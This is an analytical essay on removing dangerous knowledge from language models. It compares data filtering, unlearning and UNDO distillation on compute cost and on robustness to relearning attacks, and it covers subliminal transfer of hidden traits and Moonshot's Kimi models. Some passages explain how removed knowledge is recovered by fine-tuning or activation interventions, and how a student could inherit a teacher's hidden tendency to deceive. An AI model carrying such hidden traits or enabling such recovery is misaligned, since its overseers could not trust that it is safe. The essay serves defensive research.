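The argument about timing is stronger. Lee described unlearning followed by distillation as mainly a way to respond to a problem, whereas filtering requires a developer to predict which documents will produce a dangerous capability. Developers often can't judge a model's capabilities until they have trained it. O'Brien and colleagues quote three warnings from 2025. Anthropic activated stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make weapons. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution,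 and Google DeepMind warned that a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro might reach a critical level. A developer in this position can't filter the data for a model it has already trained.

Many developers already distil large models into smaller ones that take less compute to run. Lee and colleagues argue that unlearning the large model first would make the small one more robust at "minimal additional cost". This seems right for compute, since the unlearning step is so short. But it supports Unlearn-and-Distill rather than partial retraining, because these developers already run a full distillation. Unlearn-and-Distill also protects only the small model. The large one still has the knowledge in its weights, so the developer has to keep it private.

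### How the options change with time

The available options and their costs depend on when the developer discovers that a topic is dangerous.

| When the developer discovers the need | Option | Extra compute, as a share of one pretraining run | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Filter the data | About 1% | Filtered baseline |
| After a share s of the run | Start again with filtered data | s, plus about 1% | Filtered baseline |
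| After the run | Unlearning | Well under 1% | Little |
| After the run | UNDO | About 30% | About half the baseline's gain |
| After the run | UNDO at its strongest | 60–80% | About the baseline's |
| After the run | Full new run with filtered data | About 101% | Filtered baseline |

The UNDO figures come from small models and are measured in training steps. The 1% figure for filtering comes from O'Brien and colleagues' document filter, and filters that read every token can use more than 1% on small models.

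If a developer discovers during training that knowledge needs to be removed, starting again may take less compute than finishing and repairing the model. Stopping a quarter of the way through wastes 25% of the run's compute, while finishing the run and then applying UNDO would take about 30% extra and give only half the robustness gain. Starting again takes less compute than UNDO at its strongest setting if the developer stops before the run is about 60% complete. Testing checkpoints for dangerous knowledge during training is therefore worthwhile, although an early checkpoint may not yet show what the finished model will know.

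The table also leaves out the training that comes after pretraining. After either a partial or a full retrain, the developer must repeat instruction training and any reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. This reduces the relative saving from a partial retrain. If these stages take half as much compute as pretraining, for example, a full retrain uses the compute of 1.5 pretraining runs in total and a half-length repair uses the compute of 1, so the saving is a third instead of a half.

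A developer can instead suppress the knowledge in the current model and filter it out of the training data for the next one. This would suit a company that keeps its weights private and plans to replace the model soon. Extensive partial retraining makes more sense if the current model will stay in use for a long time, or if the developer wants to publish its weights.

### Using a short run as a trial

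Lee argued that developers do want something like UNDO, because data filtering works but is expensive to refine by trial and error. In response, Roger conceded that UNDO at 10% of retraining compute could be a very good way to reduce the risk of a full distillation run, and so was much more relevant than he had thought.

A simple model, which is only an illustration and doesn't come from the discussion, shows when such a trial pays for itself. Suppose a full run costs 1 and fails with probability q, in which case the developer fixes the fault and repeats the run once. The expected cost is

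1 + q

Now add a trial that costs 0.1 and detects a fault with probability d. If the trial detects the fault, the developer fixes it before the full run. The expected cost becomes

1 + 0.1 + q × (1 − d)

This is lower than before if

q × d > 0.1

If the full run has a 30% chance of failure and the trial detects half of all faults, q × d is 0.15, and the trial lowers expected compute from 1.3 to 1.25 full runs. If the full run has less than a 10% chance of failure, the trial can't reduce expected compute even if it detects every fault. This calculation leaves out false alarms, which make a trial less worthwhile, and any effects of failure other than wasted compute, such as a delayed release, which make it more worthwhile.

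The chance of detecting a fault is the hardest number to estimate. A short UNDO run should reveal practical problems, such as distillation text that doesn't cover some important ability, but it may be much worse at revealing whether the teacher leaks the unwanted knowledge. On the straight line from the language setting, a sound 10% run would reach a robustness share of only about 0.17, which the developer would have to distinguish from something closer to zero. In arithmetic, robustness hardly improved until the damage was heavy enough to need a longer repair, so a 10% trial might show no improvement even if the plan was sound.

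A small student with random starting weights could test for leaks more directly. In a full distillation, the teacher takes 2 operations per parameter per token and a student of the same size takes 6. If the student has a tenth of the parameters and trains on a tenth of the text, the trial takes

(2 + 0.6) / 8 × 0.1 ≈ 3%

of the operations in the full distillation. Training a filtered model of the same size for comparison would bring the total to about 4%. Any knowledge the student shows beyond the filtered model's level probably came from the teacher's outputs, because the student inherited no weights. But a small student may fail to pick up a leak that a larger one would learn from, so passing this test wouldn't guarantee that the full run would succeed.

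### Losing general ability

The 5% tolerance in UNDO's stopping rule could erase the gains from much of an expensive training run for a leading model. On the illustrative curves used earlier, a 5% higher loss is equivalent to skipping the last 22% to 39% of the original run, which may be as much training as the repair saves. A longer repair would recover more of the lost ability but take more compute.

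Unlearning might also become robust without this kind of damage, which would weaken the case for partial retraining. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) compares 50 unlearning runs, all followed by the same fine-tuning attack. It divides each run at the point where retain-set loss rises 0.1% above its starting value. Forgetting before that point mostly survived the attack, while later forgetting was usually reversible. The paper concludes that unlearning is reversed because it disrupts the rest of the model.

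This result is hard to reconcile with the view in *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that robust removal requires damage. It also seems to conflict with Deeb and Roger, who recovered most of the removed facts even when unlearning had barely affected general performance. The difference may be one of degree, since 0.1% is a very strict limit and the methods that Deeb and Roger tested may have had most of their effect beyond it. The 50 runs were also tested against only one attack, and a stronger one might restore more. If the result held up in larger tests, a developer could get durable removal with a tiny fraction of UNDO's compute.

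### Passing a test that was too weak

A repair that passes a weak test can do more harm than one that fails and wastes compute, because the developer may then release a model that still has the knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of unlearning methods, describes an example from Łucki and colleagues. A model scored 64.4% on the WMDP biology questions before unlearning. After unlearning, an intervention on the model's internal activity brought its score back to 64.7% without changing any weights. Asking the unlearned model the same questions without this intervention would not have revealed that it still had the knowledge.

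A successful partial retrain is especially easy to mistake for complete removal because it improves the model's results. If relearning takes ten times as long as it did after unlearning alone, the developer has evidence that the protection is better, but not that the knowledge is gone. To check for remaining knowledge, the developer would also need to try unusual prompts and interventions on the model's internal activity, and repeat all the tests, including relearning, after the later stages of training.

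### Hidden traits passed on by a teacher

Subliminal learning is another risk of distillation. In the first experiments on it, student models picked up a teacher's preference for a particular animal from data that never mentioned the animal, but only if they had started from the same weights as the teacher.

According to the theory, as *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) summarises it, a student that starts close enough to its teacher will acquire the teacher's traits. A short calculation shows why. Let Δ be the difference between the teacher's weights and the student's, and let J describe how the outputs on some text respond to small changes in the weights. If Δ is small, the two models' outputs differ by about JΔ. A training step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

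δ = η × Jᵀ J Δ

and therefore

δ · Δ = η × ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. It may change weights that affect the student's behaviour on other subjects.

In UNDO, the repair might therefore move the damaged student back towards the knowledge suppressed in its teacher's weights, even when the training text is harmless. This is an inference from the theory, not an experimental result. It is most plausible when α is low, because at α = 0.8 the student and teacher are too far apart for the approximation to apply. Robustness increased with α in Lee and colleagues' experiments, so any such effect did not cancel the benefit of the damage.

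More recent evidence makes it less certain that a student with new random weights avoids the problem. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained students on number sequences from teachers with an animal preference. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The table covers the models with 160 million parameters, which made up most of those tested.

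| How the student and teacher were related | Students that exceeded every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

The increase is in the probability of naming the animal. The effect therefore does not require shared starting weights, although it is usually much weaker without them. Some preferences passed between models with different architectures.

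Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's output probabilities, as UNDO does, but on text that the students had written themselves. The preference passed to the students in fewer training steps. In one experiment, excluding animal names from the loss greatly reduced the effect, but some of it remained when the student and teacher came from the same model. Removing the obvious words from a teacher's outputs may therefore not be enough to stop a leak.

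A preference for bears is far simpler than a body of scientific knowledge, so these results don't show that a student can learn virology in the same way. Lee and colleagues found that students with random weights relearned Korean slowly, which is more direct evidence about knowledge. The risk may be greater for propensities than for knowledge. An UNDO student that inherits a hidden tendency to deceive is no worse than the original model, but its developer might wrongly assume that the damage and repair had removed the tendency.

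Tang and colleagues did not test UNDO, and it is unclear whether anyone else has tested it for subliminal learning. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers know little about how to prevent the effect without harming useful learning. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) propose a way to find a hidden trait without knowing what it is. They train on several different datasets from one teacher and look for the weight change that the resulting updates share. In their tests on animal preferences, they recovered the trait and could suppress it with almost no effect on the student's other tasks. With UNDO, every student would also undergo the same general repair, which might make the trait harder to separate.

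### Published and private weights

A company that keeps its weights private can monitor prompts and answers, block users, and change its safeguards after release. Its users can attack the model only through prompts or whatever fine-tuning the company allows. Methods that need little compute do fairly well against prompts. When O'Brien and colleagues put 16 worked examples before each biology question, circuit breaking held up better than filtering, but filtering did better on average against an automatically optimised prompt. For a private model, a full or partial retrain may therefore add little protection against ordinary users, though it would still help if someone stole the weights.

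Robust removal can also help a company show that its model is safe. O'Brien and colleagues cite several earlier works arguing that resistance to many kinds of tampering is strong evidence that a model lacks a harmful capability. Such evidence might be useful even to a company that never publishes the model's weights.

The developer of an open-weight model can't add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded, so any repair has to come before the weights are published, and there may be little time for it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model that Moonshot AI launched on 16 July 2026, with plans to publish the weights by 27 July. Eleven days is enough for brief unlearning, but probably not for retraining a large share of a leading model.

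### What an attacker has to pay for

Researchers have so far mostly compared defences by how many fine-tuning steps they can withstand. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the number of steps may not be an attacker's main obstacle, because someone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run several thousand at very little extra cost. Good training data could be much harder to obtain.

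A rough calculation supports their claim about compute. Their largest relearning test took about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. On a processor that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and rents for an assumed $3 an hour, it would take about nine hours and cost less than $30. The same test on a model with 3 trillion parameters would cost about $11,000 if every parameter took part in each prediction, and less if only some did.

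By comparison, O'Brien and colleagues report that the creators of WMDP spent over $200,000 on its datasets and evaluations. They suggest that good fine-tuning data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help. Truly dangerous material might be even harder to collect.

However, the $200,000 is a weak guide to what an attacker would pay. It covers three subjects and includes the test questions, which an attacker doesn't need. A dataset also has to be made only once, and anyone with a copy can use it on every later model. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't understand well how the effort spent on a dataset affects fine-tuning results.

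The argument also holds only if the knowledge is absent from the model. An attacker would need only a small sample of facts about the subject to recover the rest from the unlearned models that Deeb and Roger tested, because the weights still contain it. If the model never learned the facts, or has truly lost them, the attacker has to provide each one.

The experiments with UNDO don't show whether partial retraining removes facts or only makes them slower to recover. At a robustness share of 0.5, half the facts could be gone, and an attacker would have to find them elsewhere. Or all the facts could remain but take longer to bring back, in which case a small dataset and more compute would be enough. Because compute is cheap, the second outcome would be worth far less to the developer of an open-weight model.

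### What developers report doing

Moonshot provides the most detailed recent example of a developer removing knowledge from an open-weight model. On 24 October 2026, it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it places in the 3-trillion-parameter class, and said it had removed data about cyberattacks from the model's training. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed this material from its mid-training data and its reinforcement-learning tasks. On this account, Moonshot left the earlier, larger part of pretraining unfiltered.

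Moonshot also trained a version without these measures. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, that version scored 90.5% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and the released version scored 81.0%. The released version still did better than its predecessor. Nobody outside the company has verified the results. ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026) adds that Moonshot acknowledges the model can still identify security flaws.

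The 9.5-point drop might mean that most of the relevant knowledge came from earlier pretraining, but the comparison can't establish this, because Moonshot also wanted to keep the model's general programming skills, which are useful for finding vulnerabilities. The score also measures only what the model can do at release. Once the weights are public, anyone will be able to fine-tune the restricted version on the missing material, and the news reports give no results for this.

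One of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance* has since said the paper made filtering look better than it is. He worries that companies will treat filtering as a complete solution for open-weight models, although attackers can fine-tune the models or supply the missing information in a prompt. The same criticism would apply to partial retraining, which is at best almost as robust as filtering.

Outsiders have little information to check such measures. NVIDIA, which hosts a page for the earlier Kimi K3, notes that Moonshot's model card does not disclose the specific pretraining datasets or how the company collected and labelled them. Moonshot also reported using its measures for K3.1 Pro while training a new model, not to repair a finished one. There is no clear public example of a developer using UNDO or a similar partial retrain on a commercial model.
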